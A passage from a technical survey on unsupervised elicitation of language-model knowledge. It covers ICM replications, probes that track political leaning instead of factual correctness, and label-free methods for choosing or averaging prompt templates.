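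ICM is also a few-shot method, so the space may have hurt it more than it hurt zero-shot prompting. Its score may also be more sensitive to the space because the formula for mutual predictability, as written, uses the probability of the label itself. Any probability the model gives to numbers therefore lowers the score, even when the ratio of True to False stays the same. A tenfold drop in the label's probability would lower the score by 2.3 per label, or 115 after multiplying by α, enough to make the search reject nearly every new label. The actual drop was presumably far smaller, because a few examples teach a model to answer True or False, but nobody has measured it.

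The error affects some comparisons more than others:

- **ICM and golden labels.** If both used the same prompts, the space handicapped both. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples should also have taught the model the format. The near-tie between them is probably the safest of the published comparisons, although the ICM labels themselves came from a search with the faulty prompts.
- **ICM and zero-shot prompting.** The baseline had its own prompt, so the direction of any bias is unclear. A clean format might have raised both figures.
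- **ICM and simpler unsupervised methods.** Shrivastava and colleagues ran their own methods without the space but took the ICM figures from the original paper. Their finding that bootstrapping with consistency does about as well as ICM may therefore be unfair to ICM, as they acknowledge.

### Attempts to replicate ICM

Running ICM again without the space would settle much of this. Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't because they had trouble getting the official code to work as published. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the author-gender task, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched those in the paper, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

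An experimenter without labels can't see where the search peaks, so stopping it there isn't a fair solution. The 46% on Alpaca looks more like the result of labels that had lost nearly all connection to the correct answers than a simple swap of True and False, which would have turned 75% into 25%. If the original experiments succeeded with the same prompts, the trailing space alone can't explain the collapse.

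The author-gender result looks worse next to a good zero-shot baseline. The published ICM result of about 80% is 15 points above the original baseline but only 5 points above the 75% that Shrivastava and colleagues measured. Their baseline may be higher partly because of their prompt format. The labels from the failed replication are less accurate than the model's zero-shot answers.

*Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a much smaller replication by mychiffonn on GitHub, left out the consistency repair. It reports 56–60% accuracy over four runs on 100 TruthfulQA examples, below the roughly 65% that a base model got zero-shot. This is weak evidence, because the models differed from those in the paper and 100 examples is very few, but it suggests that mutual predictability may not achieve much without the repair. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing consistency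 made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

Two commenters on the LessWrong post by Wen and colleagues questioned the importance of mutual predictability. One, who was mentoring follow-up research, became "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The other, who was replicating ICM, thought that consistency and "semantic anchors" mattered much more. These anchors are words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" that name the concept for each dataset. If the second commenter is right, part of ICM's success comes directly from the wording of its template, but they didn't report accuracy with and without those words.

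The mentor had also tried a version of the idea on a model's activations, looking for labels that a linear probe could predict from one another. This method nearly matched a supervised probe on several datasets but failed on a dataset of news topics, whose odd prompt format may have made truth less prominent. Shrivastava and colleagues later found that this kind of probe performs about as well as CCS.

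As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a corrected run of ICM or an explanation for the collapse, but other researchers have got the algorithm to work on different tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran it on four base models with 2,024 everyday moral judgments from the Norm Bank dataset. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose zero-shot accuracy was barely above chance. ICM can therefore work, but the failures on Alpaca and author gender show that an experimenter can follow the published settings and still get bad labels, with no way to detect this without correct answers.

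### Coherent labels and equally accurate ones

Coherent labels seem to make better examples than incoherent ones. Wen and colleagues tested this by changing labels at random until the set was as accurate as ICM's. In few-shot prompts with Llama models, the ICM labels always gave substantially better results.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. Feng also co-wrote the original ICM paper. They wanted a model to answer as a particular group would, such as people in Brazil or US Republicans. A base model labeled answers with ICM, and an instruction-tuned version of the same model used these labeled answers as worked examples for new questions.

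The comparison changed some wrong labels to right and some right ones to wrong. If 82 of 100 labels are right, correcting ten errors and introducing ten new ones still leaves 82 right. The new errors are scattered, while ICM's errors tend to fit with the labels around them.

With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy with ICM labels was close to accuracy with golden labels, at 71.7% against 71.2% on an international opinion survey and 81.9% against 81.0% on a US one. Mahbub and colleagues report that ICM labels beat equally accurate but less coherent labels by roughly eight points on both surveys. But in their detailed results for the international survey, accuracy with the less coherent labels averaged 67.0% across four splits of the data, only 4.7 points below ICM, and on one split the two were equal. Either gap is sizable for two sets of labels with the same number of errors. Across six models and four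 datasets, ICM beat the equally accurate labels in 23 of 24 combinations.

The smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues restarted the search several times from different random labels and kept the highest-scoring result. This could protect against a bad run like those on Alpaca, but only if the collapsed labels get a lower score, and the four-claim example shows that labeling everything True can score very well.

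These results support coherence as a useful property of a set of labels, but they don't show that this holds under a different template. Every labeling prompt ended with "I think this Claim is", as in the original study. Mahbub and colleagues did check one kind of robustness by asking separately about the two opposite answers to a survey question. Models with ICM examples accepted exactly one of the two more often than models with golden examples did. Their answers were therefore more consistent under one template, but this could also happen if the template had consistently led them to wrong answers.

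### The closest thing to a test of wording

Alizadeh and colleagues come closest to changing the wording under ICM. They used 8,094 statements that combine 38 human-rights claims with 213 groups of people, each in two versions. One says that a group *has* a right, and the other that it *should have* that right. The models made fewer errors on the "should have" version with both ICM and zero-shot prompting.

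Changing "have" to "should have" also changes the claim, however, and arguably makes the question better. "People from North Korea have the right to leave any country" could be a claim about international law or about what their government allows. The benchmark counts denying the right as an error on either reading. Errors may therefore drop with "should have" only because the question is clearer.

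The same dataset also suits ICM unusually well, because the correct answer to each rights claim is the same for all 213 groups. ICM's search favors labels that are predictable from one another, so it will tend to treat the groups alike, which the benchmark rewards. Averaged over the four models, ICM made errors on 4.1% of statements, compared with 12.0% for zero-shot base models.

A proper test would run ICM on one dataset with several templates that ask the same question, including one with the trailing space and one without. Each template would need several random starts because the search itself varies. The test should also keep the template that produces the labels separate from the one used at test time. ICM outputs only True and False labels, so an experimenter can produce them under one template and insert them into another. If accuracy varies with the labeling template, the wording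 has affected the labels themselves, whereas if it varies with the test template, the wording mainly affects how well the model uses them.

Computing time may be one reason that nobody has done this. The number of model runs in a search grows with the square of the number of examples, and Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B. A search took Mahbub and colleagues four to six hours. At that rate, testing five templates with three random starts each would take 60 to 90 hours for one model and one dataset.

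## Does the model answer the question in the template or a more salient one?

A good method's answers should stay the same when only the template's wording changes, but they should change when the template contains a different question about the same text. If they don't, the method isn't following the template. Canavan and colleagues found that most unsupervised methods fail in this way when the data has a more salient feature than the one the question is about.

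### How many answers should change

The LIAR dataset shows how large the change should be. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, built it from about 12,800 short statements that the fact-checking website PolitiFact had graded. Suppose that equal numbers of statements fall into each of these four groups:

| Statement | Is it left-wing? | Is it factually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing and correct | True | True |
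| Left-wing and incorrect | True | False |
| Right-wing and correct | False | True |
| Right-wing and incorrect | False | False |

The correct answers to the two questions differ in the two middle rows. A perfect method would therefore change half its answers when the template switches from one question to the other, and none when the template only rephrases a question. A method that always reports political leaning would change none in either case. It would score 100% on the first question and 50% on the second, the same as guessing.

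### Small differences between templates

Canavan and colleagues used LIAR and Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites labeled for several kinds of incivility. For each dataset, the templates differ almost only in the claim.

| Dataset | Feature asked about | Line stating the claim |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR | political leaning | Claim: The given statement is politically left-wing. True or False? |
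| LIAR | factual correctness | Claim: The given political statement is factually correct. True or False? |
| Civil Comments | toxicity | Claim: This comment is toxic. |
| Civil Comments | sexual explicitness | Claim: This comment is sexually explicit. |

The text to be judged comes before this line, and every template ends with "I think this claim is".

The tests applied several kinds of prompting and probes, including CCS and PCA, to the base model Llama 3.1 8B. One probe was trained with correct labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would find a general truth direction. The tests also included ensembles, which sum the scores of 128 or 256 probes.

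When the question in the LIAR template was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When it was about factual correctness, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except the ensembles of PCA probes. This was true even of the probe trained on correct labels for numbers. The unsupervised probes that matched leaning better did so even though Canavan and colleagues had used correct labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true".

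On Civil Comments, the template asking about sexual explicitness produced answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better, with every method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting. This result is a little weaker than the one on LIAR because toxicity and explicitness overlap. A crude sexual insult is both, so if a method matched both sets of labels equally well, its answers may have reflected general offensiveness.

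The method that worked on one dataset failed on the other, so someone without labels would have had no good way to choose between the methods. Summarizing the work in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress that the methods failed even though the prompt "clearly states" which concept the researchers wanted.

A longer description of the task may not help either. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands with a template that gave four detailed guidelines on what counts as suspicious. Unsupervised methods did poorly even when half the training examples were malicious, which they attribute partly to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so sorting by length would have been little better than guessing.

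### A professor's opinion

For GSM8K, the rival feature was the professor's opinion used in the test of cluster normalization. This opinion favors one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The template is a claim that the first solution is more correct than the second, to which Canavan and colleagues added the line "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the professor's answer.

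Adding a professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution, for example by replacing full stops with exclamation marks, left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy. Rewriting one solution in the past or future tense left most within 2 points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more salient.

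Unlike political leaning, the professor's opinion is evidence about the question in the template. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, and nothing in a zero-shot prompt indicates that this one is guessing. Suppose a model puts the odds that the first solution is right at 3 to 2, and the professor favors the second. If the model treats professors as right nine times in ten, the odds become 3 to 18, and it should choose the second solution. It would still be answering the intended question, though with misleading evidence.

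The accuracy loss still matters because real data may contain confident but wrong opinions. But the LIAR result is stronger evidence that a method has answered a different question.

### Is salience the right explanation?

Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that the methods follow leaning because it is more salient than factual correctness. They infer that it is more salient from the same result, so that result can't also confirm the explanation. An independent measure of salience would help, such as how much of the variation in the model's activations each feature accounts for before anyone fits a probe. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) provides some outside support, citing research showing that political perspective corresponds to roughly linear directions in a model's activations, which a linear probe could find. That doesn't show that these directions are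 more prominent than the one for truth.

Task difficulty could also explain the LIAR result. A reader can often guess a statement's leaning from its wording, but checking a claim about a state budget requires facts that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) found that the best accuracy in earlier work using text alone was 34.5% on LIAR's original six-grade scale. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested much newer models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Without reasoning modes or outside information, the models had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 on the six grades. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given summaries of fact-checking articles, so the main obstacle seems to have been missing information.

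Distinguishing six grades is harder than separating true from false, and DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% on the two-way version. The PCA ensembles also suggest that Llama's activations contained at least some information about factual correctness. Difficulty probably contributed to the failure on LIAR, but it doesn't explain the results on the other two datasets well. Sexual explicitness is usually plain from the comment itself, and bootstrapping could detect it, while the mathematics problems were the same with and without the professor.

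A third possibility is that the model did judge factual correctness, but with a political bias. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets from which they had removed explicitly political content. They then used these models to score 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. The left-wing statements got higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. If Llama has a similar bias, its answers about correctness would partly depend on a statement's political leaning, even though it was answering the question in the template.

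Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, and asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each claim was true. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting labeled all the liberal answers as correct. Salience could explain why the labels split along political lines, but not why the method labeled the liberal side correct.

One could test these explanations on LIAR by measuring how well each method separates correct from incorrect statements among left-wing statements and among right-wing ones separately. A method that tracked truth with a political bias would still do better than chance within each group, but one that tracked only leaning would not. If a probe trained on correct labels also failed within each group, the model probably lacked the facts. The bias should also vary by topic, because Fulay and colleagues found that their models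 preferred right-wing statements on taxation.

### Base models and instructions

Base models may also make little use of an instruction that names the intended feature. Si, Friedman and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). They gave the model 16 labeled examples that fitted two rules equally well. For instance, if every example labeled 1 was a positive film review and every example labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on cases where the rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews.

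The table shows, in percentage points, how several prompt changes affected agreement with the intended rule. The first figure in each cell is for the dataset's usual task and the second is for a rival feature.

| Change to the prompt | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction naming the feature | +1.6, −2.4 | +12.2, +24.2 |
| Answer words that suggest the feature | +11.9, +15.6 | +7.1, +24.4 |
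| Explanation after each example | +14.4, +14.3 | +6.9, +33.8 |

The instruction helped the tuned model considerably but hardly affected the base model. These are old models that also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. It does suggest that the claim line in the LIAR template may influence a base model too little to outweigh a prominent feature. This would add to the salience explanation rather than replace it, since a model that makes little use of the instruction has to rely on something else.

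Si and colleagues also found no clear preference for toxicity over rival features in Civil Comments, such as the religion or race a comment mentions. They didn't test sexual explicitness, but toxicity evidently doesn't dominate every other feature of these comments.

### Would coherence help?

Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability addresses CCS's tendency to pick up prominent features other than truth. But labels for leaning can also be mutually predictable, and they may be more so than labels for truth if the model's predictions about leaning are more confident.

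Qiu and colleagues prove that maximizing the joint probability of all the labels is equivalent to preferring the labels with the shortest description, where a more probable set counts as shorter. A simplified example shows how this could favor leaning. Suppose a model is 95% confident in each label when it judges leaning and 65% confident when it judges truth. Each statement then adds ln(0.95/0.65) = 0.38 to the log-probability of the leaning labels relative to the truth labels. Suppose also that the template makes truth 1,000 times as likely as leaning to be the intended question, which gives the truth labels an initial advantage of ln 1000 = 6.9. The leaning labels would overtake them at the nineteenth statement, and by the 256th they would lead by about 90.

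A real model may not behave like this, because every example repeats the claim line, which could reinforce the template. Bootstrapping also builds up many labels, yet it was the only method that followed the template on explicitness. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself on these datasets, so it is unknown whether ICM can follow a clear template when another feature is more salient.

### Poems about the sun

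The failure in Wen and colleagues' poem test looks similar but has a different cause. In each pair, only one poem mentioned the sun, and the template didn't say that mentioning the sun made a poem better. ICM therefore did no better than guessing, even with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

No unsupervised method could reliably succeed here. A second experimenter could use the same poems and template but prefer the poem that doesn't mention the sun. The method would get identical input from both experimenters, so it couldn't tell their preferences apart. If its labels match the first experimenter's preferences on 80% of pairs, they match the second's on 20%. Its average accuracy across the two is always 50%, whatever the method or model.

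If every pair contains one poem with the word "sun", a clustering method might separate the poems by that word, much as some probes separated Banana from Shed. The clusters still wouldn't show which poem the experimenter preferred, or whether the word mattered at all.

Wen and colleagues say the concept isn't "salient" to the model because the model's understanding of poem quality has nothing to do with the sun. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the failure sound like the one on LIAR, where the template does state its criterion but most methods don't follow it.

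### Different failures need different remedies

When the template leaves out the criterion, the remedy is to write it in. The template could state that the better poem is the one that mentions the sun. For broader aims, Wen and colleagues propose that people write a set of principles and use ICM to label which of two replies follows each principle better. People would also have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended. (Whether writing such a description already counts as supervision is a separate question.)

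When a method doesn't follow a clear template, restating the criterion may not help much, especially with a base model. An instruction-tuned model could help, although Si and colleagues found that theirs kept judging sentiment even when told to use punctuation. Another option is to change the answer words. Both LIAR templates use True and False, which don't indicate which feature to judge. "Accurate" and "inaccurate" might work better for one question, and "left" and "right" for the other. However, Si and colleagues tested such words with correctly labeled examples, which an unsupervised method doesn't have. Their explanations are even harder to use without labels, because each one states the feature's value for its example.

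Canavan and colleagues also tried weighting the probes in an ensemble by how well they did on an easy labeled task. They scored each probe on how well it ranked true number comparisons above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that scores 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6. This could reduce the influence of a probe for political leaning, which should be useless for comparing numbers. But the PCA ensembles that worked on LIAR didn't solve the problem on Civil Comments.

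An experimenter without labels can check for this failure by running a second template that asks about a suspected rival feature. If the two features seem unrelated but almost no answers change, the method probably isn't following the template. Changed answers don't prove that it is, because they can have other causes, such as a shift in bias toward True. The experimenter also has to think of the rival feature first.

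## Can the choice of template be made, or avoided, without labels?

An experimenter with several templates and no labels can still compare how confident the model's answers are under each template, how they divide between True and False, and how often they match its answers under other templates. Some methods use these observations to choose a template, and others combine templates to avoid choosing one. On benchmarks, the better methods are considerably more accurate than an average template. But most of these methods treat confidence or agreement as a sign of accuracy, which fails when the model makes the same mistakes under every template.

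### Selection by mutual information

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, choose the template under which the model's answer depends most on the input. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a template *t* and *N* inputs, they estimate it as

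I(*t*) = H( (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> P(*Y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *t*) ) − (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> H( P(*Y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *t*) )

Here P(*Y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *t*) is the model's probability for each answer to input *x*<sub>i</sub>, and H is entropy, −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*. With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the model is certain, to 1 bit, when it gives each answer 50%. A template scores high only when the first term is high, meaning the answers are balanced overall, and the second is low, meaning the model is confident about each input.

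The table compares two templates on the same four claims, with invented probabilities.

| Template | P(True) for each claim | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The model is slightly more confident under template B, but it outputs True for every claim, so its answers carry almost no information about which claim it was given.

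Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 templates by hand for each of eight datasets, making them as varied as they could, with layouts including test papers, conversations between friends and Python code. They then ran 500 inputs from each dataset through eight models, from a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With the largest GPT-3, the accuracy of the template with the highest mutual information was, on average across the datasets, 90% of the way from the mean of the 20 templates to the best of them.

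The method found the best template on three of the eight datasets, but one of the three was WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The best WiC template got only 54%, where guessing gets 50%, yet WiC counts as a perfect 1 in the average of 0.90. On COPA, another of the three, accuracy would have been much lower if the researchers hadn't happened to write one particular template. The correlation between mutual information and accuracy across templates was 0.92 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, but 0.33 on WiC.

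Smaller models did worse. On the same scale, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.64 and the six smaller models scored between 0.08 and 0.59. A dataset on which all the templates have similar accuracy can easily distort these averages. For example, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.11, but would have scored about 0.6 without COPA.

A template chosen with one model also beat the average template on another model in nearly every pairing. This result is more encouraging than the earlier ones on formats and example orders, perhaps because these templates differed in much more than punctuation.

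Sorensen and colleagues argue that confidence should indicate accuracy because GPT-3 is probably well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. They base this on research into networks whose training is stopped early, and on their estimate that GPT-3 was trained for only about 1.6 passes over its text. But a base model learns to predict text. If most people who write about broken mirrors mention seven years of bad luck, a model that is perfectly calibrated about the next words can assign high confidence to that false claim.

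*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) interprets the method as reducing the uncertainty that a confusing template causes. This seems right, since a less confusing template lets the model settle on an answer, but that answer is not necessarily correct.

### Confident answers to a different question

Mutual information doesn't depend on which statements got which probabilities. The next table assigns template A's four probabilities to the four kinds of statement in LIAR in two different orders. Both templates ask whether the statement is factually correct.

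| Statement | Correct answer | P(True), template A | P(True), template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing and correct | True | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left-wing and incorrect | False | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Right-wing and correct | True | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right-wing and incorrect | False | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under template A, the model sorts the statements by truth and gets all four right. Under template C, it sorts them by political leaning and gets two right. Mutual information is 0.40 bits in both cases, and would be the same for a template that reversed every answer in the first column and got nothing right. If the model were more confident about leaning, giving 0.95 and 0.05, template C would score 0.71 and the method would choose it. Something like this could easily happen, since Canavan and colleagues found that most methods' answers followed political leaning even with a template about correctness.

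Rare answers cause a different problem. If one claim in a hundred is true and the model is certain and correct about every claim, mutual information is 0.08 bits, because nearly all the answers are False. A template that gave a random half of the claims 0.7 and the other half 0.3 would score 0.12 bits and be chosen instead. This score is as unsuitable as calibrating to an even split when one answer is rare.

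### Entropy, familiarity and agreement

Lu and colleagues use a label-free method to choose among the 24 orders of four worked examples. They first have the model write its own test inputs, by letting it continue from the examples in every order and discarding the labels it produces. They score each order by either global or local entropy. Global entropy is the entropy of the predicted labels' frequencies, so it is high when the model predicts all the labels about equally often. Local entropy is the average entropy of the individual predictions. With either score, they keep the four highest-scoring orders.

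High local entropy means low confidence, so this criterion favors what mutual information penalizes. Each choice makes some sense given the failures it was meant to avoid. In the bad orders that Lu and colleagues found, the model confidently gave nearly every input the same label, and a less confident order at least avoided that. Mutual information penalizes this failure through its first term, so its second term can reward confidence.

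Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, choose templates by how familiar the prompt is to the model, without using the answers. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. They paraphrase a small set of handwritten templates to get about 100 candidates, fill each with 1,000 inputs, leave out the answers, and pick the templates with the lowest average perplexity.

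The idea is that a model does a task better when the prompt's wording is close to its training text. On a news-topic dataset, the 175-billion-parameter OPT model's accuracy was 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all templates for this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. For film reviews it was 0.14, although the idea predicts a negative correlation.

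Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, use agreement between templates:

1. Run every template on the unlabeled data.
2. For each template, add up the differences in probability between the model's first and second choices. Divide the templates into two clusters by this total and discard the less confident cluster.
3. Average the log-probabilities from the remaining templates, and use the top answer to each question as a stand-in for the correct label.
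4. Choose the template that matches these stand-in labels most often.

The table compares the reported gains. Lu and colleagues give theirs as a percentage of the baseline, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy would count as 10%.

| Criterion | Favors templates or orders that | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Global entropy | spread predictions over all the labels | 13% relative, 11 tasks |
| Local entropy | leave the model less confident | 9.6% relative, 11 tasks |
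| Low perplexity | resemble familiar text | 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, 7 tasks |
| Agreement | give the same answers as the other templates | 2.8 points, 11 tasks |

The gain from ordering examples is large partly because some of the models were old and small. On film reviews, choosing the order by global entropy raised the accuracy of a 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 74.5% to 84.8%, while the largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%.

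Choosing templates by low perplexity raises accuracy slightly on average, but individual tasks show large gains and losses. With Bloom, a 176-billion-parameter multilingual model, accuracy rose by 10 points on one news dataset and fell by 12.5 on another. With OPT, it fell on three of the seven tasks. Perplexity also doesn't seem to reflect what makes a template suit a particular model. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity templates but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate. Accuracy did vary less among low-perplexity templates. For Bloom, its standard deviation was 2.6 points among the three chosen templates, compared with 7.5 among the handwritten ones.

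Liao and colleagues tested selection by agreement on T0, which had already been trained on prompted examples of many other tasks. Average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 63.5%. About a third of that gain came from CommitmentBank, where accuracy rose by 10 points on a test set of only 56 questions. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the chosen template agreed with the stand-in labels 94.95% of the time and was 86.3% accurate. Two others each agreed 94.58% of the time and were 82.3% accurate. If agreement was measured on the 277 RTE test questions, as the percentages suggest, the chosen template led by only one question. The worst template was easier to identify, since it had both the lowest agreement (82%) and the lowest accuracy (73%).

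### Choosing by the method's own loss

CCS and ICM each optimize a score that can be computed without labels, so an experimenter could run either method under several templates and keep the best-scoring run. For CCS, this means keeping the template with the lowest loss. Doing so could rule out templates under which the probe finds nothing consistent. It wouldn't distinguish truth from other features, because a probe for any yes/no feature can in theory reach zero loss, as Farquhar and colleagues proved. For example, a template that makes political leaning especially easy to separate could have the lowest loss.

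The ICM score has a similar weakness. In the earlier example with four claims, labeling everything True scored higher than the correct labels. Choosing the template with the highest score could therefore favor one that makes the model repeat the same label, unless the repair step removes the contradictions first. The scores also depend on how much probability the model gives the label words, which differs between templates for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

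### Testing the criteria together

These results come from different models, datasets and templates, so the gains aren't directly comparable. *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests all the criteria except the method-specific losses on the same 13 datasets, with 100 zero-shot templates per dataset. It covers ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters, and the results below are for the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model.

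No criterion was best everywhere. Mutual information did well on datasets with imbalanced labels, and global entropy did well on balanced ones, as expected, since it favors evenly spread predictions. Selecting for low perplexity or high local entropy did worse on average than picking a template at random. This need not contradict the original studies, because Lu and colleagues were ordering worked examples, and Gonen and colleagues always put the input before the instruction. But it does mean that a criterion can stop working when applied to a different kind of template.

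They also tested choosing, for each question, the template that makes the model most confident. This did well on balanced datasets, but if one template makes the model 99% confident in True whatever the claim, that template will be chosen for nearly every question.

The best existing criterion, global entropy, picked templates with an average F1 score of 0.597, which is 88% of the 0.680 averaged by the best template on each dataset. Sorensen and colleagues report 90%, but their figure measures the share of the distance from the average template's score to the best template's, so the two percentages aren't comparable. If the average template here had scored, hypothetically, 0.50, global entropy would have covered 54% of that distance.

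Yang and colleagues then combined parts of the criteria. Their best combination before calibration added global entropy to confidence on each question, which raised F1 to 0.645. Calibrating the probabilities and using a version of mutual information raised it to 0.676. Their calibration divides the probability of each answer by the average probability that the same template gives it over the whole dataset:

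*q*(*y* | *x*, *t*) = P(*y* | *x*, *t*) / [ (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> P(*y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>, *t*) ]

Under template B, the average probabilities were 0.875 for True and 0.125 for False. Dividing by these averages gives a claim with P(True) = 0.9 a score of 0.9/0.875 = 1.03 for True and 0.1/0.125 = 0.80 for False, so it stays True. The claim with P(True) = 0.8 scores 0.91 for True and 1.60 for False, so it becomes False. Unlike the calibration that Burns and colleagues used, dividing by the averages doesn't force an even split between True and False.

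Calibration with a thousand real inputs improved more than half the templates on all 13 datasets. Contextual calibration, which uses three empty inputs, made more than half of them worse on seven datasets, probably because those inputs give a poorer estimate of a template's bias.

Yang and colleagues knew that their combination worked and perplexity didn't only because they measured F1 against golden labels. An experimenter with a new task and no labels has to assume that the same criterion will work. The study also excluded highly imbalanced datasets, where a method that always gives the most common answer could look good by accident.

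### Optimizers and judges

An automatic prompt optimizer can find a better template than any on an existing list, because it uses a language model to write new templates, scores them, and generates variations of the ones that did well. The scores usually come from labeled examples, but the optimizer can instead use another language model to judge which of two templates led to better answers.

Whether this counts as label-free depends on how the judge was trained. If developers trained it on human ratings or correct answers to other tasks, those labels influence the choice of template, even though nobody labeled the task at hand. The judge can also make the same systematic errors as the model it is judging, or rate answers highly just because they sound good. A base model could judge without such training, but someone would have to choose a template for it too.

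### Averaging over templates

An experimenter can avoid choosing by asking each question under several templates and combining the answers. The simplest way is to average the probabilities:

P̄(*y* | *x*) = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>k</sub> P(*y* | *x*, *t*<sub>k</sub>)

Instead of averaging the templates' probabilities, one can take a majority vote or average the log-probabilities. These rules can give different answers. If three templates give True a probability of 0.55 and a fourth gives it 0.05, True wins the vote three to one, but its average probability is 0.43, so averaging gives False. Averaging log-probabilities penalizes an answer even more when one template gives it a very low probability. When Liao and colleagues used each rule to make their stand-in labels, the chosen templates' accuracy was 63.5% with log-probabilities, 63.0% with voting and 62.7% with plain averages. These differences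 are too small to show which rule is best.

Averaging over templates requires one run of the model per template. Sorensen and colleagues averaged only the five with the highest mutual information and did at least as well as with all 20 on seven of eight datasets, using a quarter of the runs. Averaging five also protects against the occasional template with high mutual information but low accuracy, since the other four can outweigh it.

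Averaging is particularly good at removing a bias toward one answer word if the templates ask opposite questions. Suppose a model is biased toward Yes. It gives Yes a probability of 0.6 when asked whether a false claim is true, and 0.8 when asked whether the same claim is false. The second answer implies a 0.2 probability that the claim is true, so the average is 0.4 and the combined answer is correct. Averaging twenty paraphrases of the first question might have left the answer wrong, because they could all share the bias toward Yes.

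CCS can be trained on several templates together instead of one, as it was in the original experiments, but Farquhar and colleagues found that this made little difference to accuracy.

### Training for agreement

A model can also learn to give the same answer under every template, which makes the choice of template matter less. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) introduced a method for this, swarm distillation, and reports that it beat the original 3-billion-parameter T0 on 9 of 11 datasets, with a gain of about 10 points on RTE. It also beat self-distillation, which trains a model on its own predictions, on 9 of 11. The swarm distillation scores use combined answers from several templates, so some of the gain over the original model may come from combining them.

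The training fills several templates with the same unlabeled input and pushes the model's answer under each one toward its answers under the others. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) proves what this does. Let *q*<sub>i</sub> be the model's current answer probabilities under template *i*, held fixed as a target, and let *p*<sub>j</sub> be the probabilities being trained under template *j*. KL(*q* ‖ *p*) measures how far *p* is from *q*. With weights *w*<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1,

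Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> KL(*q*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>j</sub>) = KL(*q̄* ‖ *p*<sub>j</sub>) + constant, where *q̄* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub>

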